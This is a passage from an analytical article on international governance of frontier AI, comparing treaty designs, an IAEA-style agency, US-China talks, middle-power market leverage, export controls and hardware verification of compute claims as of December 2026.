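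A considerable advantage of this design is that the United States and China wouldn't have to let foreign officials see their developers' models, because national regulators would deal with the companies. But as with the conditional treaty, each country would have to trust the other's regulator unless the organisation could inspect companies itself. Trager and colleagues include such inspections as a service for governments that want them. Their proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its armed forces.

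### Would an IAEA for AI be stronger?

An older and simpler proposal is to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like it for superintelligence in May 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported the idea. The draft would create an organisation to monitor and enforce a cap on training compute, and its members would meet at least once a year to review the cap.

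Trager and colleagues raise two doubts about the IAEA model. International inspectors who deal directly with companies might spread the techniques that the rules are meant to contain. The IAEA also leaves punishment to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

An AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA in one respect. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to concentrate on the countries furthest ahead in AI, which have the most to hide and the most power to refuse inspections.

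Creating the agency could also take too long. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but the treaty that gave it most of its present inspection work dates from 1968. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review doubt that governments can agree on any new treaty or institution soon. These researchers would instead strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and safety institutes. That could begin immediately, but it would mostly produce voluntary promises, which wouldn't reassure a rival much.

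### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country can develop. The channel is still a reasonable beginning, because Scher and colleagues list a hotline between the two governments among the steps that could prepare for a treaty.

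Other governments want to go much further. In September, Singapore, the European Union and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. That month, Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks, which a UN envoy described as a way to oversee information-sharing about incidents.

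Singapore's foreign minister also proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and fill in the detailed obligations later. This makes the convention easier to sign but can postpone the difficult part for years. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first binding limits on emissions didn't take effect until 2005.

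The American government objects to handing such problems to global bodies. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said in October that cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions or global governance frameworks". He would rather work with "trusted and willing partners" than wait for an agreement everyone can accept. He was not discussing a treaty on AI development, but frontier models are now a large part of the cybersecurity problem.

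Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. The National reported on 4 December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later that month. Such a coalition can start quickly because it doesn't have to persuade reluctant countries to join. For the same reason, it won't bind the United States or China unless they choose to join or need something its members have.

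That something could be customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to admit only AI products that have passed safety tests and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on a common plan before the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva. This resembles certification, except that it would put pressure on companies directly, because losing all those markets at once would be expensive for OpenAI and Google.

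The countries would also lose something by shutting out American AI, so a threat to do so is believable only if they could manage without it. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, finds that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best models. It adds that other countries haven't yet copied the EU's AI law, though they did copy some earlier European rules.

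Governments that control chip supplies could instead use export controls, which slow a rival without its consent. Amodei supports a new measure to restrict China's access to chips, but it faces opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Export controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which inspectors would find harder to track. And they give it a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep it behind.

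### Is the obstacle political or technical?

Chatham House calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". It says that the United States has no reason to accept international limits because it can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. It thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation.

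Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that better verification could let both countries slow down without trusting each other. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system is meant to prove narrow claims, such as that a data centre is only serving users, without revealing the model or its training data. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing similar tools against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures.

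Both companies develop this technology, so they benefit if governments want it. Lucid's arrangement deserves more confidence than a company's own demonstration, because the attackers control the test plan. But a system that works on a few racks of chips with a cooperative owner may not work on 100,000 chips whose owner is determined to cheat.

If the verification tools work, they will address China's objection better than the American one. Chatham House describes China's objection as being to what inspectors would see, and engineers can limit how much they see. If the United States expects to win the race and prefers to make its own rules, it would still have no reason to sign an agreement, however good the sensors were. But Chatham House also reports that people often oppose a slowdown because they fear losing the race to a rival. Verification would help with that fear, but nobody knows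 how much American resistance would remain if the fear were gone.

The history of nuclear testing partly supports both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after scientists from each country had measured explosions at the other's test site and negotiators had agreed on stronger checks. Better measurement helped, but the scientists could visit only because relations had already improved.

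Verification methods also take years to develop, so governments need to start work before a crisis. If a crisis next spring made both countries willing to stop, they would have only the methods that already existed, and might end up with another promise that neither could check. Amodo says it needs governments to tell it which claims matter most. American and Chinese officials could use their dialogue to choose one claim, such as that a data centre isn't training new models, and let engineers from both countries try to prove it at one site in each country.
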